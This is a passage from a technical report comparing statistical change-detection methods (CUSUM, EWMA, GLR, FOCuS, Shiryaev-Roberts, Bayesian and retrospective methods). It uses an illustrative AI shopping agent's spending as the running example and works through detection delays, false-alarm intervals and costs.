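EWMA's lead for small shifts mostly disappears if CUSUM is tuned for them too. For δ = 0.1 and a false-alarm interval of 500, Siegmund's formula gives a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.05 a delay of about 240 purchases, close to the EWMA figures above. (The 166 purchases in the previous section were for a CUSUM that watches only for increases.)

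Theory slightly favours CUSUM when false alarms must be very rare. In *Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift*, Srivastava and Wu (1993) tuned EWMA optimally, let the false-alarm interval grow large and measured the delay long after monitoring began. They found EWMA less efficient than both CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts. At a false-alarm interval of about 460, however, the loss at δ = 1 is only 2%, as the table shows.

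All of these comparisons assume a known baseline. In *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017) instead simulated 50,000 baseline samples, some with only 50 observations, and set up each chart as if the estimated mean and standard deviation were exact. The intended false-alarm interval was 200, but the actual interval differed from sample to sample. It varied least for EWMA, more for CUSUM and most for Shewhart's chart, where the interval's standard deviation reached 1,362. This favours EWMA for a new agent with a short history. However, the study covered only false alarms, so it does not show which chart detects a real shift sooner when the baseline is uncertain.

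### Inertia

EWMA has no reset, so if the agent has recently bought mostly cheap things, E may be well below $40 when the shift begins. It then has to climb back before it can approach the upper limit, an effect engineers call inertia.

With λ = 0.01, E is at or below $35.75, one standard deviation under the baseline, about a sixth of the time. From $35.75, its expected value takes 53 purchases at the new level to return to $40. CUSUM's reset prevents this, so its worst-case delay is the delay from a fresh start.

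The last column of the table above is therefore comparable with CUSUM's delay at start. At δ = 1, EWMA's worst-case delay is 13.3 transactions, against 10.4 for CUSUM, and at δ = 2 it is 6.25 against 4.01. At δ = 0.25, even EWMA's worst-case delay is shorter than CUSUM's, but partly because an EWMA that starts next to the lower limit often crosses it by chance. Such an alarm shortens the mean delay even though it signals a shift in the wrong direction.

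Lucas and Saccucci considered the worst case highly unlikely. Milder inertia is common, but the columns for a quiet period already include its effect, which delays EWMA's detection very little. The worst case matters more to someone who wants a guarantee for each stream than to someone who watches thousands of streams and cares about the average.

### Adding a Shewhart limit

Heavy averaging also makes a chart slow to react to a single very large purchase. With λ = 0.05 and L = 2.615, an EWMA at its baseline signals for a single purchase only if the purchase exceeds about $540. If E is at its lower limit, the purchase has to exceed $1,020. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 always signals for a purchase above $370, but one tuned for δ = 0.1 can miss a purchase of $950.

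The usual remedy is to add a Shewhart limit, as ASTM Standardization News recommends for both charts. This limit has to be wider than usual to avoid too many false alarms. In *Design and Analysis of Simultaneous Control Charting Schemes*, Abeygunawardana (2007) combined a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart that each had a false-alarm interval of 1,000, and the combined interval fell to 510. With every scheme set to an interval of 370, adding the Shewhart chart sped up detection of large shifts but slowed detection of small ones.

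Lucas and Saccucci recommend limits of 4 to 4.5 standard deviations for an EWMA with a false-alarm interval of 500. For the agent, any purchase above a threshold of $280 to $310 would trigger an immediate alarm. Under the normal model, two-sided limits at four standard deviations cause about one false alarm in 16,000 purchases, but the long tail of real purchase amounts would make false alarms more frequent.

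They also present the extra limit as protection against inertia. That works for large shifts, but it does almost nothing for the agent's $6 rise, because fewer than one purchase in 20,000 would exceed $280 even after the shift.

If large purchases are rare but legitimate, the opposite adjustment may make more sense, because an alarm for each one is a nuisance. Lucas and Saccucci tested a rule that ignores a single observation beyond four standard deviations but signals if two occur in a row. They advised factories against using it routinely, because outliers are themselves a sign of quality problems. Buying a washing machine isn't a sign of a problem in a household's spending, so the rule may suit spending data better than manufacturing data.

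### The dispute over newer weighting schemes

Since the 1990s, and especially since about 2010, statisticians have published dozens of charts that weight past data in other ways. A double EWMA feeds the output of one EWMA into a second, and a triple EWMA adds a third. The progressive mean gives every observation since the start equal weight. Mixed charts feed an EWMA into a CUSUM or the reverse. Many of the papers report faster detection than the standard charts. *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues, 2026) adds a chart for dependent data.

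Knoth, Woodall and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, reject most of this work. They object first that nearly all of the comparisons of detection delay assume the shift is present from the first observation. This favours charts with a long memory, because their statistics then include no ordinary spending from before the shift.

The progressive mean, for example, takes longer to detect a shift when more ordinary purchases come before it. If the agent's average purchase is $46 from the beginning, the mean of its first 500 purchases will be about $46, or 2.2 standard errors above the baseline. If 2,000 ordinary purchases come first, the overall mean after 500 shifted purchases will be only about $41.20, or one standard error above the baseline.

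The double EWMA has a milder form of the same defect. With λ = 0.1, it gives the latest purchase a weight of 1% and the purchase nine transactions earlier almost 4%. Knoth and colleagues cite a principle from Tze Leung Lai's 1974 work that an observation should not gain weight as it ages.

They also object that researchers often compare a new chart with a weak competitor, an ordinary EWMA with the same λ. A double EWMA with λ = 0.1 has a longer memory than an ordinary EWMA with λ = 0.1, so it does better on small shifts. An ordinary EWMA with a smaller λ would get much the same benefit.

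Knoth and colleagues repeated one such comparison, between a CUSUM and a mixed chart that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM. The original comparison used a plain CUSUM with k = 0.5, which suits a shift of 1, so they lowered k to match the mixed chart's longer memory. The mixed chart then detected a shift of 0.5 slightly sooner than the CUSUM only if the shift came within the first five observations. The CUSUM detected a shift of 1.5 sooner wherever it came. *The Case against Generally Weighted Moving Average (GWMA) Control Charts* (2021) gives a similar result for another family of weights. At a shift of 0.5, an EWMA with λ = 0.152 did better than both of the generalised charts it was compared with, while an EWMA with λ = 0.25 did relatively poorly.

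Knoth and colleagues would instead measure the average delay in detecting a shift at a given transaction, among streams that have not yet had a false alarm, and repeat this for later and later shifts. For ordinary CUSUM and EWMA charts, the delay soon settles at a constant value. In Lucas and Saccucci's calculations, this value differs from the delay at the start by about 10% when the false-alarm interval is 100 and by less than 2% when it is 5,000. The delay for late shifts is generally more useful for assessing a spending monitor, because an agent may buy groceries without incident for a year before an update or a new supplier changes its habits. A chart that is fast only in its first week would be little help in detecting that change.

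*Comparisons of steady-state optimal EWMA and DEWMA charts* finds that the double EWMA still outperforms the single EWMA in some situations, despite the critics' case against new schemes. The paper accepts that earlier comparisons were often flawed because they used the same smoothing weight for both charts. It tunes each chart separately for the same shift and compares them after a quiet period.

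## Change-point methods for shifts of unknown size and date

Tuning a CUSUM requires guessing the size of the shift in advance. Change-point methods estimate the size from the data, along with the date when the shift began. Sequential change-point methods run while purchases come in and signal as soon as the evidence for a shift is strong enough. Retrospective methods divide a finished record, such as last year's purchases, at the points where the distribution seems to have changed.

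### Why a weekly significance test fails

An obvious way to watch the illustrative shopping agent is to run an ordinary significance test every week, comparing its average purchase since monitoring began with the baseline of $40. At the 5% level, one such test has a 5% chance of reporting a shift that hasn't happened. Each further test adds another chance of error. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the probability of at least one false positive when researchers keep testing accumulating data:

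| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

A year of weekly tests therefore has about a one in three chance of a false alarm. The risk would grow faster if the tests did not share most of their data. Fifty separate tests, each on one week's purchases, would give a false alarm 92% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) found a rate close to Pocock's in simulated survey data, where testing after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, produced a false positive in about 35% of runs. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that someone who never stops testing is certain to get a false positive eventually.

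Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test, about 1% if ten are planned. That works for a clinical trial, but a spending monitor has no planned last test. "Anytime-valid" tests don't need one, and in the survey simulation they kept false positives below 5% however often the researchers looked. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) describes a drawback. A detector that limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm can't also keep its delay below a fixed bound for all start dates. A shift after five stable years can take longer to detect than one after five stable weeks. Most sequential methods therefore accept occasional false alarms and control the average time between them.

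### Scanning over start date and size

The generalised likelihood ratio, or GLR, compares the baseline with every possible shift, whatever its start date and size, and takes the one that fits best. For normal data and a known baseline, the best-fitting size for a given start date is simply the average standardised amount since then. The statistic after purchase n is therefore

G(n) = largest value over j of (z(j) + … + z(n))² / (2m)

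where m is the number of purchases from j to n. A monitor for overspending considers only starting points with a positive sum.

In the grocery example, where orders rose from an average of $120 to $140 at order 6, G reaches 5.34 at order 14. The best-fitting start is order 6, with an average of about $142 from then on. A CUSUM tuned for the true $20 rise has a value of 5.3 at the same point. On the same scale, G is never lower than the CUSUM value, because the shift sizes GLR searches include the one CUSUM uses. But this search also fits random variation more closely, so GLR needs a higher limit to keep the same false-alarm interval.

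GLR, like CUSUM, is asymptotically optimal, according to Wang and Xie's *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). At practical false-alarm intervals, though, the delay added by GLR's higher limit depends heavily on the size of the shift. With a false-alarm interval of 10,000 purchases, GLR takes about 17 purchases to detect an increase of δ = 1, compared with 15 for a correctly tuned CUSUM. At δ = 0.1, the agent's $6 rise, it takes roughly 1,400, compared with about 600. These figures come from approximations of the kind that David Siegmund and E. S. Venkatraman developed in 1995.

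The difference is so large because GLR also tests for big, sudden shifts. More than half of its false alarms come from runs of ten purchases or fewer, and the limit has to be high enough to keep these rare. Someone who cares only about small, lasting shifts can leave out short runs. Scanning only runs of at least 100 purchases cuts the delay for the $6 rise to roughly 850.

A direct scan also requires a lot of computation, because there are 10,000 possible start dates by the 10,000th purchase. The usual shortcut is to check only a window of recent dates. Wang and Xie give a minimum length for this window, which is the natural logarithm of the false-alarm interval, divided by the average evidence per purchase after the shift. For the agent, that is 9.2/0.005, or about 1,840 purchases. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) points out that this rule is difficult to apply because the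 best window depends on the size of the shift, which is unknown.

### How FOCuS makes the full scan cheap

Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, found a way to scan every start date and size without a window. Their algorithm, FOCuS, runs the CUSUM recursion for all shift sizes μ at once:

Q(μ) = max(0, previous Q(μ) + μ(z − μ/2))

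Q is now a curve over μ instead of a single number, and its highest point measures the evidence for a shift. Each possible start date contributes a parabola, and at each μ, Q equals the highest parabola. A new purchase changes all the existing parabolas by the same amount at any given μ, so a parabola that is below at least one other at every μ will stay that way. The computer can therefore permanently delete that start date.

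Very few dates remain as candidates for the start of a shift. Imagine a string pulled tight underneath a graph of the running total of z. The best-fitting start of an increase can only be where the string bends. If nothing has changed, the string bends on average in at most ln(n) + 1 places after n purchases, which is fewer than 10 after 5,000 purchases and fewer than 15 after a million. Romano and colleagues processed a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer. *A Constant-per-Iteration Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) describes a method that reduces the work further, to a constant amount per observation.

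FOCuS computes GLR exactly, so it has the same delay. Romano and colleagues compared it with a set of ten CUSUMs tuned for different sizes, all with a combined false-alarm interval of a million observations. The ten CUSUMs were slightly faster when the true shift matched one of their sizes, but FOCuS could be substantially faster when it didn't. With 20 CUSUMs, the differences were small. A handful of CUSUMs would therefore do nearly as well for a single household's agent. FOCuS is more useful to a company that watches many fast streams and can't narrow down the shift in advance. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides it as free software, with versions for counts, skewed amounts and dependent data.

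### Adding up the start dates

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which sums the likelihood ratios for all start dates, has a recursion as simple as CUSUM's:

R = (1 + previous R) × likelihood ratio of the new purchase

R can be understood as the total value of a series of bets. Before each purchase, a gambler stakes $1 on a shift that begins with that purchase. The purchase's likelihood ratio then multiplies the value of every bet placed so far. While spending is as intended, this ratio averages 1, so the bets neither gain nor lose on average. After n purchases, the gambler has staked n dollars, so R averages n.

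If the alarm sounds when R reaches 500, R is at least 500 at every alarm. When there is no shift, the average value of R at the alarm equals the average number of purchases up to that point, so the average number of purchases before a false alarm is at least 500. Shin and colleagues extend this argument to statistics that don't require a particular distribution.

When the shift size is known, the procedure works about as well as CUSUM. In the grocery example, R reaches 360 at order 12, so the procedure would signal there with a limit of 335. CUSUM with h = 4, which has a false-alarm interval of 335, signals at the same order.

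When the size of the shift is unknown, one can run several of these procedures, each tuned to a different size, and average their statistics, which keeps the guarantee. With five equally weighted sizes, one of them correct, the statistic for the correct size has to grow to at most five times the limit before the average reaches the limit. For the agent's $6 rise, log-evidence accumulates at an average of 0.005 per purchase, so this takes about ln(5)/0.005, or 320, extra purchases, compared with about three at δ = 1. Giving half the weight to the size that matters most reduces the agent's extra delay to about 140 purchases.

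Another option is an adaptive CUSUM, which keeps re-estimating the size of the shift from recent purchases. Wang and Xie note that estimating the new distribution takes fewer observations than proving that a change has happened. But the early estimates would still be poor for a shift as small as the agent's.

### Bayesian online detection

In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) calculate a probability for every possible "run length", the number of observations since the last change. After each purchase, the run length either grows by one or, if a change has occurred, resets to zero. The user supplies the prior probability of a change at each step, called the hazard. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each run length by the probability of the new purchase given the earlier purchases in that run. It then assigns a fraction of this product, equal to the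 hazard, to a reset and the rest to the longer run.

"Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection" applies its method to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, with a hazard of 1 in 250, to find changes in volatility. The computation for each new observation grows with the length of the record, but discarding very unlikely run lengths keeps it roughly constant on average.

The result is a probability, which is easier to act on than a value of G or R, but it depends on the hazard. In the grocery example, if the size of the rise is known and the household expects a change once in 100 orders, the odds that one has happened by order 14 are about 9 to 1. If it expects a change once in 1,000 orders, the odds are slightly worse than even. The start date is also uncertain. If a change has happened, the chance that it began at order 6 is only about one in four.

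When the size is unknown, the user must also specify which new levels are plausible. A wide range makes small shifts harder to detect, because most of the prior probability goes to levels that fit the data badly. The method has no built-in false-alarm interval, so a user who needs a particular interval has to find the alarm limit by simulation.

| Method | What the user sets, besides the alarm limit | Work for the nth purchase | Delay compared with a correctly tuned CUSUM |
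| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | Size of the shift | Constant | About the same |
| Average over K sizes | The K sizes and their weights | K updates | With equal weights, up to about 2 ln(K)/δ² purchases longer |
| GLR, direct scan | Nothing | Grows with n | Slightly longer at δ = 1, more than twice as long at δ = 0.1 |
| GLR with FOCuS | Nothing | About ln(n) checks | Same as the direct scan |
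| Bayesian online detection | Hazard and plausible new levels | Grows with n unless unlikely run lengths are dropped | Depends on the priors |

### Dividing a finished record

Retrospective methods face a different trade-off. Every extra change point makes a model fit better, even if nothing changed, so the usual approach charges a penalty for each one. It chooses the division of the record that minimises

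total cost of the segments + β × number of change points

For normal data, the cost of a segment is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, with each distance measured in standard deviations. A common choice for the penalty β is the Bayesian information criterion's ln(n) per extra parameter, which is 7.6 for one new mean in a record of 2,000 purchases. The Akaike criterion's penalty is 2, which is so low that the method will usually split a record of that length even if nothing changed.

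There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, but the best one can be built up step by step. If the last change comes after purchase t, the best division of the earlier purchases doesn't depend on what follows. The lowest cost up to purchase s is therefore

F(s) = smallest value over t of F(t) + cost of purchases t + 1 to s + β

This still means checking every earlier t for each s, so the work grows with the square of the record's length. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) speeds up the search with an algorithm called PELT. If F(t) plus the segment cost for purchases t + 1 to s is at least F(s), a last change at s will always be at least as good as one at t, so PELT can drop t permanently and still find the exact optimum. An older method, binary segmentation, splits the record at the best single point and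 then splits each part again. It is usually faster than PELT but less accurate.

Under certain conditions, PELT's running time grows linearly with the length of the record. The most important condition, according to *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014), is that changes keep occurring as the record grows. The record of an agent whose spending shifts once in several years doesn't meet this condition, but PELT can still process a few thousand purchases quickly.

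The penalty is a bigger obstacle. If the agent's $6 rise falls exactly in the middle of a record of n purchases, splitting the record there lowers the cost function by about δ²n/4, apart from random variation. With 2,000 purchases, the reduction is 5 and the penalty is 7.6, so PELT will often report no change. The reduction equals the penalty at about 3,200 purchases.

### How precisely a shift can be dated

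The best estimate of the start date is the split that most closely fits the data. For small shifts, the error in this date multiplied by δ² follows a fixed distribution, a standard result given in *Parametric change point detection with random occurrence of the change point* (2022). Halving the shift therefore quadruples the error. The average error is 3/δ² purchases in either direction. For a single series, Jushan Bai's 95% confidence interval, which Wang and Shao (2020) use in *Dating the Break in High-dimensional Data*, is the estimate plus or minus 11/δ².

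For the agent, that is an average error of 300 purchases and an interval of plus or minus 1,100. At 100 purchases a month, the interval covers nearly two years.

A shift can be beyond doubt even when its date is uncertain. Suppose the agent makes 5,000 purchases at an average of $40 and then 5,000 at $46. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $1.20, so a $6 rise is five standard errors. Another 5,000 purchases would make the rise more certain but would hardly help to date it, because only purchases near the change carry information about when it happened. Moving the estimated date by 100 purchases puts those 100 on the other side of the split and leaves the other 9,900 where they were. Those 100 provide an average log-likelihood ratio of 0.5, which makes the true date only about 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one.

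If a software update and a new supplier arrived 100 purchases apart, spending data alone aren't enough to determine which of them raised the average. With 1,400 purchases between them, the typical likelihood ratio is about 1,100 to 1, which is enough to tell them apart.

Even the wide interval may be too narrow for a short record. *Continuous Record Asymptotics for Change-Points Models* (2018) gives an example with 100 observations and a small break. Bai's interval covered 55 of the observations but missed the true break date. A more conservative method produced an interval that included the date, but it covered 95 observations.

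Dating a shift just after an alarm is even harder, because the monitor stops when the data look unusual. Saha and Ramdas solve this by testing each possible start date and keeping those that the data don't rule out, while accounting for how the alarm works. Their method can be used with any detector, but its guarantee covers only alarms that come after a real change, since a false alarm has no true start date to find. In simulations with δ = 1 and known averages, CUSUM signalled about 13 observations after the change, and the 90% confidence set contained 9 to 12 dates. If that size is scaled by 1/δ², the set for the agent's shift would contain roughly 1,000 dates.

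### Gradual shifts

These methods are all designed to detect steps, but spending may also rise gradually. Suppose the agent's average purchase rises by two cents with each purchase, reaching a $6 increase after 300. A CUSUM tuned for a $6 shift has an allowance of $3, so its sum has no upward trend for the first 150 purchases. Over the next 150, it gains as much on average as it would from 75 purchases at the full $6 increase. The alarm therefore comes at about the same time as it would for a $6 step at purchase 225.

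If the ramp continues, a method that scans over step sizes detects it nearly as well as a detector designed for ramps. The step that best fits a steady ramp covers the latest two-thirds of it and captures eight-ninths of the evidence available to the specialised detector. Because evidence from a ramp grows with the cube of its length, the specialised detector needs only about 4% fewer purchases to reach the same limit. A detector that scans for ramps also captures eight-ninths of the evidence from a step, but it needs about 12% more purchases than one designed for steps. Scanning for steps is therefore a reasonable choice for an alarm, even if a ramp is just as likely.

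Methods designed for trends help more with describing what happened. When a step is fitted to a gradual rise, the best-fitting one starts a third of the way through, so the estimated date is too late. In a finished record, PELT divides a gradual rise into a series of steps. If the average rises by two cents per purchase for 3,000 purchases, the division PELT chooses has about four segments of 750 purchases, each about $15 above the last. A reader could easily take these for three sudden changes and look for three causes. Romano, Ward and colleagues list retrospective programs that fit changes in slope instead, including cpop and trend filtering, which can represent the same record as a single steady rise.

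## How many transactions detection takes

The delays quoted so far are hard to compare because their false-alarm intervals range from 200 to a million transactions. With the interval fixed at 10,000 purchases, a properly tuned CUSUM takes about 15 purchases to detect a shift of one standard deviation and about 605 to detect the illustrative shopping agent's $6 rise, which is a tenth of a standard deviation.

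These figures and the others below are calculated, not measured. The calculations assume that purchases are independent and follow a normal distribution, that the baseline is exactly right, and that the average rises in a single step. They also assume a CUSUM tuned to the true size of the shift, with its sum at zero when the shift begins. Real spending breaks most of these assumptions, and the next section corrects for that.

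### Lorden's bound

Lorden's lower bound gives a quick estimate of the shortest possible delay:

delay ≈ ln(ARL0) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per transaction, in log-likelihood units, for the new distribution over the old one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by noting that each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and that the detector has to collect ln(ARL0) units before it stops.

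The logarithm comes from an argument that Bartroff and Tartakovsky set out. If each of CUSUM's parallel Wald tests has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average wait for a false alarm from any of them is at least 10,000 purchases. To keep its chance that low, each test must reach a likelihood ratio of 10,000 before raising an alarm, and ln(10,000) is 9.21. A delay of about 9.21/D is therefore achievable, and by Lorden's optimality result, no rule can do better in the limit.

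For normal data, D is δ²/2, and the bound becomes

delay ≈ 2 ln(ARL0) / δ²

For the agent, D is 0.005, so the rule gives 9.21/0.005, or 1,842 purchases. Other detection problems are far easier. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* looks for where a language model starts making things up, using 33 measurements per token (a word or part of a word). It estimates D at about 3.5, so one token provides about as much evidence as 700 of the agent's purchases.

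Because δ is squared, halving the shift quadruples the delay under this rule. Over n purchases, the ratio of the extra spending to the standard deviation of the total is δ√n. If δ is halved, n must be four times as large to give the same ratio.

Ram and Ramdas extended the bound to baselines known only to lie within some range. D is then the new distribution's divergence from the permitted baseline that is hardest to tell apart from it. In the earlier example of a usual average between $38 and $42, a new average of $46 is only $4 above the top of the range, so D falls from 0.005 to 0.0022 and the bound is 2.25 times as large.

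### Siegmund's approximation

Lorden's bound is exact only as the average interval between false alarms approaches infinity. For a finite interval, Moustakides proved that no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, so the minimum can be found by calculating CUSUM's delay accurately.

David Siegmund's approximation, published in 1985, treats the CUSUM sum as a continuous path. A real sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots its limit, so the formula adds 1.166 to h to compensate. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give it in a form that covers both false alarms and delays:

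average run length = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166

Here Δ is the average movement of the sum per purchase, leaving the resets aside. Before the shift it is −k, and afterwards it is δ − k. With the usual allowance of k = δ/2, these are −δ/2 and +δ/2. Writing x for δb then gives two short formulas:

ARL0 = 2(eˣ − x − 1) / δ²

delay = 2(e⁻ˣ + x − 1) / δ²

The first formula gives x for a chosen false-alarm interval, and the second gives the delay for that x. For the agent, 2/δ² is 200, so eˣ − x − 1 has to equal 10,000/200 = 50. Rewriting this as x = ln(51 + x) and starting from a guess of 4 gives ln(55) = 4.007, which is close enough. The delay is 200 × (0.018 + 4.007 − 1), or 605 purchases. The decision limit h is 4.007/0.1 − 1.166, or about 38.9.

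The approximation is very accurate for small shifts. For k = 0.1 and a false-alarm interval of 1,000, the formula gives a limit of 14.763, and Bourazas lists 14.764. The approximation is slightly less accurate for larger allowances. For k = 0.5 and h = 5, it gives a false-alarm interval of 938 and a delay of 10.3 at δ = 1, compared with 931 and 10.4 in the SAS tables.

The table shows the results of the same steps for six shifts, all with a false-alarm interval of 10,000. The last column is for a threshold alarm with only an upper limit, set 3.72 standard deviations above the mean to give the same interval.

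| Shift δ | Rise in the agent's average | CUSUM limit h | CUSUM delay | Lorden's rule, 2 ln(ARL0)/δ² | Threshold alarm's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $60 | 7.4 | 15 | 18 | 305 |
| 0.5 | $30 | 13.1 | 49 | 74 | 1,550 |
| 0.25 | $15 | 21.9 | 153 | 295 | 3,830 |
| 0.1 | $6 | 38.9 | 605 | 1,842 | 6,760 |
| 0.05 | $3 | 54.6 | 1,480 | 7,370 | 8,210 |
| 0.025 | $1.50 | 69.8 | 3,020 | 29,500 | 9,060 |

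In the CUSUM column, halving the shift multiplies the delay by less than four. The factor is 3.3 from δ = 1 to 0.5 and only 2 from 0.05 to 0.025. The delay would quadruple if the false-alarm interval quadrupled too, because x depends only on ARL0 × δ². At δ = 0.05 and an interval of 40,000, the delay is 2,420 purchases, four times the 605 at δ = 0.1 and an interval of 10,000. Keeping the interval at 10,000 allows more false alarms relative to the length of the wait, which shortens the delay.

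### Why the simple rule overstates the delay

At δ = 0.1, Lorden's rule gives a delay three times as long as CUSUM's. In the bottom row, it gives a delay of 29,500 purchases, which can't be a true minimum because an alarm that went off at random once in 10,000 purchases would have a delay of only 10,000.

The theorem is sound. It multiplies the bound by a factor that approaches 1 as the false-alarm interval grows. The simple rule drops this factor, which is still far from 1 for small shifts at an interval of 10,000.

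Most of the discrepancy comes from the limit. While nothing has changed, the CUSUM sum goes through repeated runs that start at zero and end either at the limit, with a false alarm, or below zero, with a reset. Wang and Xie show that the false-alarm interval is the average length of a run divided by the chance that a run ends in a false alarm. If the limit is *a* on the log-likelihood scale, that chance is at most e⁻ᵃ, and a run lasts at least one purchase, so the interval is at least eᵃ. A limit of 9.21 therefore guarantees an interval of 10,000 purchases.

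For small shifts, the true interval is much longer than this guarantee. Each purchase moves the sum very little, so attempts tend to last longer, and far fewer than e⁻ᵃ of them succeed. At δ = 1, the true interval is about 6 times eᵃ. At δ = 0.1, it is about 200 times eᵃ, so a limit of 3.9 is enough. After the correction for overshoot, the agent's sum has to climb 4.0 units instead of 9.21. At 0.005 units per purchase, that takes about 800 purchases instead of 1,842.

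The reset accounts for the rest. It cancels dips below zero soon after the shift, which saves almost one unit of evidence. This is equivalent to about 196 purchases and brings the total down to 605.

The gap closes very slowly as false alarms become rarer. These are the figures for the $6 rise:

| False-alarm interval | CUSUM delay | Lorden's rule | Rule divided by delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
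| 1,000 | 243 | 1,382 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 605 | 1,842 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 1,046 | 2,303 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,504 | 2,763 | 1.8 |

At δ = 0.1, the rule comes within 10% of the true delay only when the false-alarm interval is about 10³⁰ purchases. The rule is still useful for comparing problems and for large shifts, but for a small shift in spending it overstates the delay so much that a workable monitor would seem too slow to use.

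The table also shows that making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Once the interval between false alarms is long, each tenfold increase in it adds about 460 purchases to the delay.

### Threshold alarms and planned tests

The threshold alarm takes 6,760 purchases to detect the $6 rise, about 11 times as many as CUSUM. The ratio is largest for medium-sized shifts, reaching about 32 at δ = 0.5. It is smaller for very small shifts because neither delay can be much longer than the false-alarm interval, and CUSUM's delay approaches that interval as the shift shrinks.

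CUSUM's delay also varies less, relative to its mean, than a threshold alarm's. The continuous-path model behind Siegmund's formula gives a standard deviation of about 370 purchases around a mean of 605, so a wait of 300 or 1,000 purchases would not be unusual.

A more demanding comparison is with a single planned test. Suppose that someone decides in advance to collect n purchases and test once, at the 5% level, whether their average is above $40. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ, n has to be

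n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / δ)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. At δ = 0.1, this gives 618 purchases, nearly the same as CUSUM's average delay. But the planned test has an advantage that a monitor lacks, because all 618 purchases come after the shift. It also misses one shift in five.

Repeating this test on each successive block of 618 purchases would turn it into a monitor, with a false alarm on average once in 20 blocks, or about every 12,400 purchases. If the $6 rise is equally likely to begin anywhere in a block, the average delay is about 790 purchases, compared with about 645 for a CUSUM with the same false-alarm interval. The repeated test is slower partly because ordinary purchases dilute the shifted ones in the block where the rise begins. Wang and Xie classify fixed-window tests like this one as Shewhart charts, which aren't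 asymptotically optimal because they don't search over possible start dates.

The block test is much slower than the CUSUM if the shift turns out to be large. For a $60 rise, the block test takes about 350 purchases, mostly because it has to wait for the block to end. The same CUSUM, still tuned for a $6 rise, takes about 44.

### From purchases to months and hours

How long 605 purchases take depends on the spender. US consumers made an average of 47 payments a month in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve survey in which 6,079 people recorded every payment they made over three days in October (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026, *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*). At that rate, detecting the 15% overspend takes about 13 months on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 months.

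The 47 payments include rent, utility bills and payments to other people, so a shopping agent would handle only some of them. Thirty were made in person. Even if an agent made all 17 of the others, detection would still take three years on average. The survey's average also varied with income, from 31 payments a month in households with incomes below $25,000 to 58 in those with $150,000 or more.

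| Stream | Rate | Average delay for the 15% rise | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US consumer, remote payments only | 17 a month | 36 months | 49 years |
| Lowest household incomes | 31 a month | 20 months | 27 years |
| US consumer, all payments | 47 a month | 13 months | 18 years |
| Highest household incomes | 58 a month | 10 months | 14 years |
| Illustrative agent | 100 a month | 6 months | 8 years |
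| Company's purchasing agent | 2,000 a day | 7 hours | 5 days |

Every row uses the agent's illustrative mean of $40 and standard deviation of $60, which don't come from the survey. Amounts would vary much more in a stream that includes rent.

The last column suggests that an interval of 10,000 purchases between false alarms doesn't suit everyone. A consumer hardly needs to limit false alarms to one in 18 years. Allowing one every two years, or about every 1,130 purchases, shortens the detection delay to about 258 purchases, or five and a half months. A company that makes 2,000 purchases a day might find a false alarm every five days intolerable. Allowing only one a year raises its delay from 605 purchases to about 1,440, which is still only 17 hours.

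Someone who sees only monthly totals can do nearly as well. At 100 purchases a month, the $6 rise moves the illustrative agent's average total from $4,000 to $4,600, a shift of one standard deviation. For these totals, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of 6 months with a false alarm every 100 months, the same as for individual purchases. Each month, the householder subtracts $4,300 from the total, adds the result to a running sum, and resets the sum to zero if it is negative. The householder investigates when the sum passes about $1,710, or 2.849 standard deviations, the limit for this chart in Bourazas's table. The fixed $5,800 budget takes 44 months to detect the same rise.

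### What the shift costs before the alarm

On average, the agent overspends by 605 × $6, or about $3,600, before the alarm sounds. This amount doesn't depend on the speed of the stream, so the company's purchasing agent loses as much in 7 hours as the consumer does in 13 months, if both accept a false alarm every 10,000 purchases.

A smaller shift does not necessarily cost less in total, because it goes undetected for longer. The next table gives the average loss for shifts of different sizes. In the third column, the CUSUM is tuned separately for each shift. In the fourth, it is always tuned for a $6 rise.

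| Rise per purchase | Delay, CUSUM tuned for each shift | Loss, CUSUM tuned for each shift | Loss, CUSUM tuned for $6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | 15 | $900 | $2,500 |
| $30 | 49 | $1,470 | $2,600 |
| $15 | 153 | $2,290 | $2,820 |
| $6 | 605 | $3,630 | $3,630 |
| $3 | 1,480 | $4,440 | $4,820 |
| $1.50 | 3,020 | $4,530 | $5,300 |
| $0.75 | 5,000 | $3,750 | $4,320 |
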